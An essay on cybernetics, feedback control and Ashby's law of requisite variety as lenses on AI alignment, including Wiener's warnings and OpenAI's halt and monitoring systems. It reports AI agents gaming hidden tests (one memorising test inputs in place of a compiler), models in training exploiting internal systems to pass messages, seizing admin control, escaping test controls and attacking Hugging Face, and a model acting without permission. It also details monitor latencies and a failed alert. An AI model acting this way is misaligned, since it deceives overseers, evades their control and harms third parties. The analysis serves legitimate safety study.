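# Cybernetics and systems theory as approaches to AI alignment

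## Feedback, regulation and the reward-maximising picture of AI

Cybernetics is the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback, including machines, animals and organisations. The mathematician Norbert Wiener popularised the name, from a Greek word for the art of steering, with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most alignment work starts from the idea of a machine maximising a score, but some researchers now think cybernetics has something to add. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the missing science of AI agents built on large language models.

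### A thermostat

A household thermostat illustrates most of the ideas the field starts from. A textbook chapter, Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, describes one wired to a gas furnace. Someone sets the target temperature, called the set point, to 65°F. A sensor measures the room's temperature. The controller subtracts the reading from the set point and, if the room is too cold, opens the gas valve. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it, so the temperature rises to slightly above 65°F. The controller then shuts the valve, the house cools, and the cycle repeats.

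A thermostat works through a feedback loop, a circular process in which the measured effect of one action shapes the next. The feedback is negative because the action opposes the error. The loop controls the sensor's reading, not the temperature of the house, so a thermostat near a lit fireplace will read 68°F while someone in the study shivers.

In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the controller's rule is u = K(r − y), where r is the set point, y the measurement and u the correction. The gain, K, is the size of the correction per unit of error. High gain is attractive because it reduces the effect of disturbances. In the Pearson chapter's simplified car example, a 1% slope slows the car by 5 mph if the throttle stays at the setting for 65 mph. With the speedometer reading fed back and a total gain of 100 around the loop, the same slope slows the car by about a twentieth of a mile per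 hour.

That calculation ignores the time a car takes to respond, and high gain can destabilise the loop when that time is included. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Designing Control Systems* (2011) works through the arithmetic for a robot that must stop at a set distance from a wall. The same arithmetic applies to an idealised room with a set point of 20°C, a starting temperature of 16°C, no heat loss, and a unit that can heat and cool. At each step the unit changes the temperature by the gain times the error, so the new error is (1 − gain) times the old one.

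| Gain | Sensor delay | Temperature at successive steps (°C) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 16, 18, 19, 19.5, 19.75 | settles smoothly |
| 1 | none | 16, 20, 20, 20, 20 | correct in one step |
| 1.5 | none | 16, 22, 19, 20.5, 19.75 | overshoots, then settles |
| 2.5 | none | 16, 26, 11, 33.5, −0.25 | swings ever wider |
| 1 | one step | 16, 20, 24, 24, 20, 16 | swings without end |

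Without delay, the loop settles at any gain between 0 and 2, and fastest at 1. The last row keeps the gain at 1, but its sensor reports the temperature from one step earlier. When the room reaches 20°C, the controller is still working from a reading of 16°C, so it heats again. One step of delay lowers the upper limit on the gain from 2 to 1, and the gain that settles fastest falls to a quarter. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that with a second step of delay, even the best gain settles more slowly.

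In positive feedback, by contrast, the action enlarges the deviation. Language models provided an example in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The trained models mentioned creatures more often. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts that their outputs were then used to fine-tune new models, which picked up the habit in turn. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The loop spread the habit to other modes.

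### Regulators and essential variables

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, supplied terms that apply to both thermostats and animals. His simplest example is a laboratory water-bath that must stay between 36°C and 37°C. The temperature is the essential variable, a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive or count as working. Cold draughts and cold objects dropped into the water are disturbances. The regulator acts between the disturbances and the essential variable to keep the variable in range.

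Ashby defined survival the same way for living things. An animal survives as long as its state stays inside the set that people have agreed to label "living", and essential variables mark the edges of that set. A mouse that changes posture or loses an ear while escaping a cat is still a living mouse, but a mouse in four pieces is not. Biologists call keeping such variables near their set points homeostasis.

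First-order cybernetics studies regulated systems as seen by an observer who stands outside them. An engineer who tunes a water-bath is in that position.

Second-order cybernetics studies systems that include the observer who describes or steers them. Paul Pangaro's *"Getting Started" Guide to Cybernetics* gives science and social systems as examples.

Systems theory studies what organised wholes have in common, whether or not they have a goal. These include organisations and societies, where it may be hard to tell what the set point is or who chose it.

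### The reward-maximising picture

Most alignment research describes an AI system as an optimiser with an objective. An objective is a rule that scores outcomes, such as the points in a video game. An optimiser is a process that looks for whatever scores highest, such as the training algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its play earns more points. In this picture, the alignment problem is to give the optimiser the right objective. This is hard because developers can rarely score what they care about, so they score a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it.

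Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the objective as written while missing its purpose. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured it in AI agents that write software, using 30 tasks that ranged from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each task had two sets of tests. The agents could see and run the first set, which tested single features. The second set was hidden and tested the same features in combination, as a real user would use them, without adding new requirements. Every leading agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones. The gap reached 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs. Giving agents more attempts did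 not reliably close the gap.

Some of that gap is probably due to incompetence. An agent may build each feature in good faith but fail to make them work together, and the weaker models did have larger gaps. The lookup table is harder to explain as incompetence. It is also not settled whether gaming increases with ability, as Rogero lists studies with conflicting results.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The Pearson chapter retells a story that illustrates it. A new worker at a nitroglycerin plant had orders to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated.

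Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect of Goodhart's law in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Chatbot training often relies on a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the data on which they trained smaller proxy models. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy alone and scored the results with both models. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score peaked and then fell (summarised in RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*). With larger proxies, the fall came later and was gentler. Because the gold model is a stand-in for people, the exact shape of the curve may not carry over to real preferences.

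Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy can be guaranteed to be unhackable. Their theorem does not show how badly any particular proxy will fail. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on the theorem.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, because things like access and computing power help with almost anything. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 fits this pattern. By Rogero's account, models in training exploited an internal software-management system for over two months, using it to pass messages and later gaining administrator control of it. In July, OpenAI models then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. Control of other people's computers seems to have been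 a means to a higher score. But the incident is only a weak test of the claim, because these were similar models with similar goals and the claim is about agents with different goals.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two activities that the word "optimiser" covers. Selection means trying an option, scoring it and trying another, as many times as resources allow. Only the final choice matters, so a bad attempt wastes only time. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that proposes and scores candidate solutions until it settles on a good one. Control means acting once, in real time, in a world that each action changes. A heat-seeking missile has one flight, and every turn changes which turns it can make next. *Control vs Selection*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport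 its user to any point in space and back, and so find the target by checking places.

Selection processes and controllers need different measures of performance. One can judge a selection process by comparing its output with an option drawn at random from the same list. A controller has no such list and takes only one path, so any judgement of how well it steered depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

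Demski was responding to an influential account of "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that carry out an optimisation of their own. The account treats a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through options and scores them against an objective it represents explicitly. This excludes thermostats, and also plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no visible internal target. It might also exclude a guided missile, even one with a world model (information it can use to predict the effects of its actions), because the missile may steer by formula without searching. Demski doubted that such systems should be excluded. He argued that a powerful controller that never searches could still be severely misaligned, though it would not plan a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating.

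Real systems nest selection and control. A chess program is a controller because every move counts and it can't take any back. But before each move, it runs a selection process over thousands of simulated continuations. That search can be no better than the program's model of the game, whereas the chosen move succeeds or fails in the actual game. Selection can also produce a controller, as when engineers train a robot's controller by trying many versions in simulation and keeping what scores well. Similarly, a modern AI agent is the product of selection during training and acts as a controller once deployed.

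The boundary between selection and control is not sharp. Demski's best attempt at a definition was that selection is offline, so only the end result matters, while control is online, so every result along the way matters. He then offered natural selection as a counterexample, since it selects but looks online, and he ended the post still somewhat confused. The distinction is useful as a rough division, though. The falling curve in Gao and colleagues' work comes from selection pressure on a flawed score. The swinging temperatures in the table come from control. They appear even when the set point is right and the sensor is accurate but late, so a correct objective does not prevent them.

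### Theorem, prediction, vocabulary

Writers who bring cybernetics to AI make claims of very unequal strength, and three grades help to keep them apart.

A theorem is proved from stated premises, so no experiment could overturn it. A small example is the result that swings in the idealised room keep growing at any gain above 2. The open question is always whether a given AI system meets the premises.

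A useful cybernetic prediction must be one that an observation could contradict and that does not already follow from the reward-maximising picture. "Coding agents will game their tests" fails the second requirement, even if it often comes true. Both requirements would be met by a prediction such as this one: if developers correct a chatbot's flattery strongly but rely on old data, its manner will swing between fawning and harsh, and shorter delays will shrink the swings. Developers could test this, and the arithmetic of gain and delay suggests it, while the idea of a wrong objective alone does not.

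Calling a test suite a "sensor" is only vocabulary, a redescription of something already known, until somebody derives a consequence from it. The same is true of much of the first principle in Wang and colleagues, which presents an agent's cycle of perceiving, reasoning, acting and revising as the counterpart of a feedback loop. The statistician Cosma Shalizi was impatient with this kind of redescription. In a notebook entry, *Cybernetics* (1996), he wrote that control in animals, machines and societies has features in common only at the very general level of "feedback" and "you must have an information channel", and that particular fields had long since absorbed such ideas. In 2021 he added that this had been a little harsh. He had assumed that people already understood the need for a working feedback channel wherever the idea was useful, and he now thought that assumption was "overly optimistic".

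## Wiener's warning of 1960 and how AI and cybernetics parted

Alignment researchers took one idea directly from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong purpose. They did not take up the other half of his warning, that machines may act too fast for people to correct them. Wiener (1960) made both points in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a paper in *Science*. Speed is a different problem from wrong purpose and needs different remedies.

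### What Wiener argued

Wiener wanted to refute the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers. A simple checkers program scores each legal move with fixed weights for pieces won, mobility and so on, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. Now and then it stops playing, works out which weights would best have matched the games it won rather than those it lost, and continues with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were clearly better than the people who wrote them. The programmers had chosen which factors to score but had not foreseen the strategy the program would learn.

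Wiener granted that people might, in principle, come to understand any machine they could build. But that might take years or generations, and if the machine finishes its task first, their criticism will come too late to control it.

Wiener then turned to goals. A learning machine needs experience, but enough experience of nuclear war to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. A machine that learns when to launch missiles would therefore have to practise on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. The war game is a proxy, like the reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

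Wiener's short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* compared such machines to magic in folk tales, which grants what people ask for and not what they should have asked for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 without specifying that their son must survive. He dies in factory machinery, and the company offers them £200 in consolation.

The last premise is the most cybernetic. Human control of a machine is itself a feedback loop, so it needs information as well as power. Wiener compared control without information to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his limbs. Similarly, people with an off switch can't control a machine if they don't know when to press it.

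Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The comparison is the weakest part of the paper, because Wiener did not show that a machine would have interests of its own before anyone gave it orders, as a Greek philosopher enslaved in Rome did. Instrumental convergence gives a better reason to expect trouble, since staying switched on is useful for almost any goal a machine might have.

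### The wrong goal and the slow correction

Near the end of the paper, in the sentence that alignment researchers quote, Wiener advises people to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. In the original, this advice is conditional on people using a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, because its action is too fast and irrevocable for them to get the data in time.

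Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did most to bring the sentence into alignment research, though he quoted it without the clause about speed. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that the standard way of building AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it, fails whenever the objective is wrong. His remedy is a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Russell and three colleagues had modelled a small version of this in 2017, called the "off-switch game". A robot may act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. If the robot is unsure how much the person values the action, and the person chooses sensibly, the robot does best by waiting. In the basic model, waiting has no downside and the person always answers in time, so the model leaves out Wiener's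 other problem, that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene.

Wiener's bottle factory shows how a wrong goal and late feedback combine. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The goal is wrong, since he wanted profit, not bottles. But if he had inspected the warehouse every Friday, the same wrong goal would have cost him only a week's production. Late feedback can also cause trouble when the goal is right, as in the room with the correct set point and a slow sensor.

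Wiener's remedies in *God and Golem* were mostly ways to keep people in the feedback loop. He wrote that people usually get what they want by comparing intermediate results with what they expected and turning back if necessary, a process in which "the feedback goes through us". The danger grows when designers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, because they must then foresee every step. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

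Wiener proposed a method for machine translation that was close to modern training from human feedback. Linguists had no complete rules for a good translation, so a learning machine would need an expert human translator as its critic, who would teach it "as a schoolteacher instructs human pupils". He thought the machine might later need only an occasional refresher course. He expected this to help an expert handle more text, not to replace the expert. The translator both supplies the goal and closes the feedback loop, which may be why the two problems are easy to confuse.

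### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program that impressed Wiener, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he allowed that a machine may seem to have intentions, but said these are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, a machine cannot act until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

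Most of Wiener's argument does not require machines to have the will that Samuel denied them. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", another of Wiener's examples, has no will either. It carries water because the apprentice told it to, and he nearly drowns because he doesn't know the words that stop it. The subsidiary intentions that Samuel described are also more worrying than he allowed, because an intermediate goal that a machine derives from a human instruction may be one that the human never considered and would have forbidden.

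Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener had thought computers too simple to be dangerous in themselves and had located the danger in human "stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel replied that Wiener had underestimated computers. He also accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" in later life with the dangers of automation, and judged those fears "largely unjustified". That judgment was reasonable for the machines of 1981, but few of them learned anything, and Wiener's argument was about machines that learn.

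### Both men's claims and the systems of 2025 and 2026

Samuel's claim can be read in two ways. The first is that everything a machine does can be traced to its program and inputs. This is true of any computer, and no observation could contradict it. The second is that a machine will not do a thing until somebody has told it how. This is a testable prediction, and it has failed. The developers of a language model write a training procedure and choose data and rewards, but nobody writes the rules by which the model acts.

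OpenAI unknowingly rewarded ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, which fits the first reading and contradicts the second. The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious case. According to OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), the models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests but had not instructed them to target Hugging Face.

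Wiener's premise about unforeseen strategies has held up well, but his picture of a literal-minded machine needs correcting. Today's language models are usually good at filling in what a request leaves out, and a chatbot asked for ways to raise £200 will not normally suggest industrial accidents. The literalism appears in training and testing, where a score replaces the request, as with the coding agent that wrote a lookup table instead of a compiler.

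Some failures do not fit the wrong-goal argument. In a 2026 account of safety for models that work for long periods, OpenAI reported that a model tended to take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal. This was partly because the models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. In such a case, the user may have stated the right purpose and limits, but the model loses track of the limits as it works, so being sure of the purpose at the start would not have prevented the failure. OpenAI also added a monitor that watches the whole run and can pause it to ask the user whether to continue, which puts a person back in the feedback loop, as Wiener wanted.

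Wiener's argument about speed can now be tested against real numbers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system that does this, measures the time from the decision to intervene. The full delay in the loop is longer, because somebody or something must first notice a problem and decide what to do.

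Under another of the company's rules, staff have 30 minutes to decide whether a security alert is a false alarm, and the process is halted unless they confirm that it is, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If they use all of that time and the halt takes the full 35 seconds, the process runs for 1,835 seconds after the alert.

| Stage | Longest time | Output at 100 tokens per second |
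|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | no stated limit | unknown |
| Review of the alert | 30 minutes | 180,000 tokens |
| Halt after the decision | 35 seconds | 3,500 tokens |

Tokens are the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and 100 per second is an assumed rate for a single agent. The halt takes up about 2% of the time after the alert, so making it instantaneous would hardly matter in this case. Halving the review time would nearly halve what the agent can do before it stops.

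Thirty-five seconds is fast enough to stop a wasteful training run, but too slow to recall a password that an agent has already sent to a stranger. Wiener's condition was "fast and irrevocable", and the second part matters as much as the first. A slow process can be just as hard to correct if its effects are permanent and nobody looks. A late halt is a single correction, so it does not cause swings like those in the idealised room, but the system can still do harm before it stops.

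OpenAI's 30-minute rule answers part of Wiener's argument. In his examples the machine keeps running while people think, but under this rule it stops if they take too long. OpenAI has also taken people out of the decision for one kind of event. Jobs stop automatically if the monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If Control Room itself fails, it also stops model output.

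Wiener wrote in *God and Golem* that a failsafe is useful against "a particular understood danger" but of little value against one that nobody has recognised. An automatic stop for internet access, for example, catches only internet access. The stop also has to work when the alarm goes off. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, says one reason for the new system was an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

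Wiener therefore wanted people's understanding of their machines to advance at the same rate as the machines' performance. In its policy paper, OpenAI similarly calls for measures to ensure "that safety keeps pace with capabilities". Neither gives a unit for comparing the two rates, which are harder to measure than the delays in a particular control loop.

### How AI got its name

By 1960 the people building intelligent machines had begun to leave cybernetics. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer workshop, written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

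Decades later, in a book review, McCarthy wrote that one reason for the name "artificial intelligence" had been "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought that field's focus on analog feedback, meaning correction by continuously varying signals, was a mistake. He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Another reason was that he and Shannon had been editing a book, *Automata Studies*, and he was disappointed by how few of the contributors wrote about intelligence, so this time he wanted a name that stated the aim.

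The split was partly about ideas and partly about one man, and it was not complete. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff's list of people who attended the 1956 workshop includes Samuel, but also Ashby and Warren McCulloch, another founder of cybernetics. McCarthy's technical objection also looks much weaker today. He preferred to represent knowledge in formal logic, but today's models are artificial neural networks, which go back to a 1943 paper by McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Training adjusts the networks' weights in many small steps, each of which reduces an error.

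The new name attracted money. In the 1960s the US defence department's research agency, ARPA, paid for large AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The main American centre for cybernetics, Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, lost its military funding and closed in the mid-1970s. A blog post, *Yes, okay, sure, but what is Cybernetics?* (2022), says that the field's influence had waned by the mid-1980s and that surprisingly few people in machine learning have heard of Wiener. The latter claim is an impression, not a survey result, but it is consistent with the loss of laboratories and funding.

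### The ancestor they share

AI and cybernetics have common roots despite their separate names. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, is the clearest case of the reward-maximising picture. Much of its mathematics comes from optimal control, the study of how to steer a system while keeping the total penalty as low as possible.

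Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, worked out the central method in the 1950s and called it dynamic programming. It assigns each state a value, V, which is the lowest total cost that any series of actions can achieve from there on. Bellman's equation links the value of a state to the value of the one that follows it:

V(state) = the minimum, over all actions, of [cost now + V(next state)]

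The equation replaces a choice among whole futures with a choice of one action at a time. Putting a minus sign in front of the costs turns them into rewards and the minimum into a maximum, which gives the form that reinforcement learning uses. (Practitioners often also multiply the future term by a discount factor slightly below 1.)

The connection is exact in the idealised room from the previous section. Let e be the error and u the correction at one step, both in degrees. Suppose each step adds a penalty of e² for discomfort plus 2u² for energy. The solution to Bellman's equation is then V = 2e², and the best action is always to correct half the error.

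At 16°C the error is 4, so the equation gives a total future cost of 32. The best action is to heat by 2 degrees, which has an immediate cost of 16 + 8 = 24 and leaves an error of 2, with a future cost of 8. The sum is again 32. Heating by 3 degrees would have a cost of 34 for the current step alone.

A thermostat that corrects half the error has a gain of 0.5, as in the first row of the table in that section. If energy is free, the same calculation gives a gain of 1, as in the second row. An engineer who picks a gain and one who maximises a reward can therefore arrive at the same controller. This is a theorem, but a narrow one, because it assumes that the engineer knows the costs and exactly how the room responds.

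Reinforcement learning drops the second assumption. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, a program estimates the value of each action from experience, without a model of the environment. After each action, it compares its old estimate with a target that combines the reward it received and the estimated value of the next state. It then moves the estimate toward the target by a fraction of the difference. That fraction, the learning rate, corresponds to the gain in a thermostat, and learning may become unstable if the rate is too high.

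Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, trace the field to optimal control and to the psychology of trial-and-error learning in animals. They also include Samuel's checkers program in the history. The program adjusted its score for a position towards the score it found by looking several moves ahead, an early form of learning from the difference between successive predictions.

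Wiener also used optimisation. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and his method chose the filter with the smallest average squared error. Cybernetics and AI therefore differ less in whether they use feedback or maximisation than in how much attention people in each tradition pay to delay, faulty sensors and the shape of the reward.

### Who is reviving the word

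The American Society for Cybernetics has kept the word in use since 1964, and several efforts have recently revived interest in the field. In 2021 the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, who had worked for Intel, founded a School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University. She wanted to train people to look after AI systems and the people and surroundings they affect, as engineering schools had once trained people to look after machines. Paul Pangaro, who has led the American society, helped start #NewMacy, a series of meetings named after the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, where early cyberneticians met biologists and anthropologists. The organisers wanted a similar mixture of fields to respond to today's AI.

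Others use the word "cybernetic" for technical reasons. Wang and colleagues apply it to the design of agents, and the researcher Roland Pihlakas has called for a "cybernetic alignment" built on goals that can be satisfied.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank in Washington, has published two essays on cybernetics. In the first, FAI's *It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026), Luke Hogg recalls that the field once asked how to steer something that reacts to being steered, and when an intervention dampens instability or amplifies it. Regulators of AI face both questions. By his account, the field receded but its ideas survived in economics, computer science, ecology and management. He concludes that would-be regulators are themselves inside cybernetic systems. The reply, FAI's *What Isn't Cybernetics?* (2026), asks what could lie outside a frame that covers everything.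 It answers that cybernetic systems need a source of new life that they can't supply themselves, and looks for that source in religion. The question is a good one, because a concept that applies to everything can't be used to make predictions. But neither essay's conclusion gives an engineer anything to test.

Cosma Shalizi describes the same absorption with less affection. In *Cybernetics*, he calls the field a science that "seems to have dissolved into the others". He argues that, as a general study of abstract machines, it becomes identical with the theory of dynamics or of computation. His example is *Spikes*, a book about how nerve cells encode information. He says people would once have hailed it as a masterwork of biological cybernetics, but now it is "just good neuroscience". He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the general science can contribute more.

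The history of reinforcement learning supports him, since the field drew on control theory without calling it cybernetics. But OpenAI's failed alert bears out his second thoughts of 2021. A feedback channel has no effect if its signal does not lead to a stop, and in 2026 one of the leading AI companies still had to repair a channel with this fault.

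## Requisite variety: how much an overseer must be able to do

An overseer must be able to detect problems and respond suitably to them. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum on how many different responses a regulator needs. Cosma Shalizi doubts that cybernetics has much left to contribute, but in his notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* he calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory" with profound consequences. In 2026 several writers used the law to argue that audits or human review cannot govern large numbers of AI agents. However, the law depends on a premise that AI oversight often fails to meet.

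### Ashby's table game

Ashby derived the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* from a two-player game. The first player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The second, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the regulator wants the outcomes to vary as little as possible.

The game below has six disturbances and two responses. Sunshine alone would warm a room by 0 to 5 whole degrees, and the regulator can either turn on a cooler that removes 3 degrees or leave it off. Each cell shows the net change in temperature.

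| Warming from the sun | Cooler off | Cooler on | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | off, giving 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | off, giving 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | off, giving 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | on, giving 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | on, giving 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | on, giving 2 |

Three outcomes remain, and no strategy leaves fewer. No number appears twice in the same response column, so a strategy can produce the same outcome for at most two disturbances, once with the cooler off and once with it on. Six disturbances therefore lead to at least three outcomes. By the same reasoning, with r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain.

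Variety is the number of distinguishable states, often given as a logarithm in bits. Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Here that is log₂ 6 − log₂ 2 = 2.58 − 1 = 1.58 bits, or log₂ 3. Ashby summarized the law as "variety can destroy variety". He stressed that no new device could overturn it, because it concerns possible arrangements in a table and "owes nothing to experiment".

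The law concerns only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. If the cooler removed only 1 degree, the best strategy would still leave three outcomes, but they would be 0, 2 and 4, so the room would be hotter. Whether three outcomes are too many also depends on the target. Someone who doesn't mind 2 degrees of warming would call the room in the table perfectly regulated.

A large stock of responses is no use unless the regulator matches them to the disturbances. Ashby covered this with a second version of the law, which uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty in bits. On the same premise, and in modern notation, it is

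H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

H(D) is the uncertainty about the disturbance, and H(E) is the uncertainty about the outcome. I(D;R) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the response carries about the disturbance. A regulator that picks at random from a million responses has a mutual information of zero, so it does not reduce the uncertainty about the outcome.

One of Ashby's exercises applies this to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. That is 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation. Perfect intelligence would not be enough either, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. The 2026 arguments about AI replace the general with a human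 reviewer and the divisions with a fleet of agents.

### When different disturbances have the same effect

The proof assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Ashby stated this premise, but later writers often drop it. Wang and colleagues, for example, state as a theorem that complete control requires a regulator with at least as much variety as its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* notes that this popular form does not hold in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

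A two-state thermostat is an even simpler counterexample. The air in a room has countless microscopic arrangements, and the furnace is either on or off. But the thermostat only has to control temperature, and most microscopic differences have no effect on that. When k disturbances share each outcome under the same response, Ashby's bound becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)

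Suppose a million draughts fall into two groups of 500,000, and all the draughts in a group cool the room equally. Then k is 500,000. With two responses, the minimum number of outcomes is 1,000,000 / (500,000 × 2) = 1, so two responses may be enough.

The term log k measures how much variety the surroundings absorb without the regulator's help. Ashby's example was a tortoise's shell, which reduces various bites and blows to the same negligible disturbance. A fencer without armour, by contrast, has to watch and parry each thrust.

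A fair comparison must also count the regulator's responses and the disturbances over the same period. A furnace that can switch on or off once a minute has two settings but 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of settings in an hour. Ashby imagined a water-bath that is disturbed 400 times in a year, each time in one of three ways. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances, but a machine with one correct response to each kind can deal with all of them.

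Thermostats are also limited because they detect a disturbance only through the temperature error it causes. If a thermostat held the temperature perfectly constant, its sensor would never detect anything to correct, so Ashby concluded that such a regulator can't be perfect. It has to allow small errors to prevent large ones. An overseer who learns of problems only through incidents has the same limitation, and needs an earlier signal if even one incident would be too many.

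### How many bits of feedback

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a sharper bound that includes the premise explicitly:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

X is the state of the system and C the state of the controller. ΔH(closed) is the drop in uncertainty about X that a controller achieves when it observes the system before acting. ΔH(open) is the largest drop it could achieve without observing it. I(X;C) is the information the controller gains from the observation. ΔH(closed) is at most ΔH(open) + I(X;C), so each bit of information from observation adds at most one bit of control.

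In one example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, a controller that cannot see the state achieves nothing, because flipping leaves the odds equal. If it can see the state, it gains one bit of information and can flip only the 1s, so the system always ends at 0. If the controller also has an action that sets the state to 0 whatever it was before, it can get the same result without seeing the state.

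The term for acting without observing is as easy to leave out as Ashby's premise. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), for example, restates the bound as the mutual information alone. The term matters for an off switch, which puts an agent into the same stopped state whatever the agent was about to do, so an overseer needs very little information to press the switch.

The data-rate theorem of control theory applies to systems whose errors grow if nobody corrects them. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, write such a system as

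Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ

Suppose a deviation from a target grows by a factor a at each step, and is also changed by random noise and a controller's corrections. The controller learns about the deviation only by receiving one of M possible messages at each step. Kostina and colleagues proved that the smallest M that can keep the deviation from growing without limit is the whole-number part of a, plus one. If the deviation quadruples at each step, the controller therefore needs five possible messages, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per step. Letting the message length vary can bring the average down towards log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but not below it.

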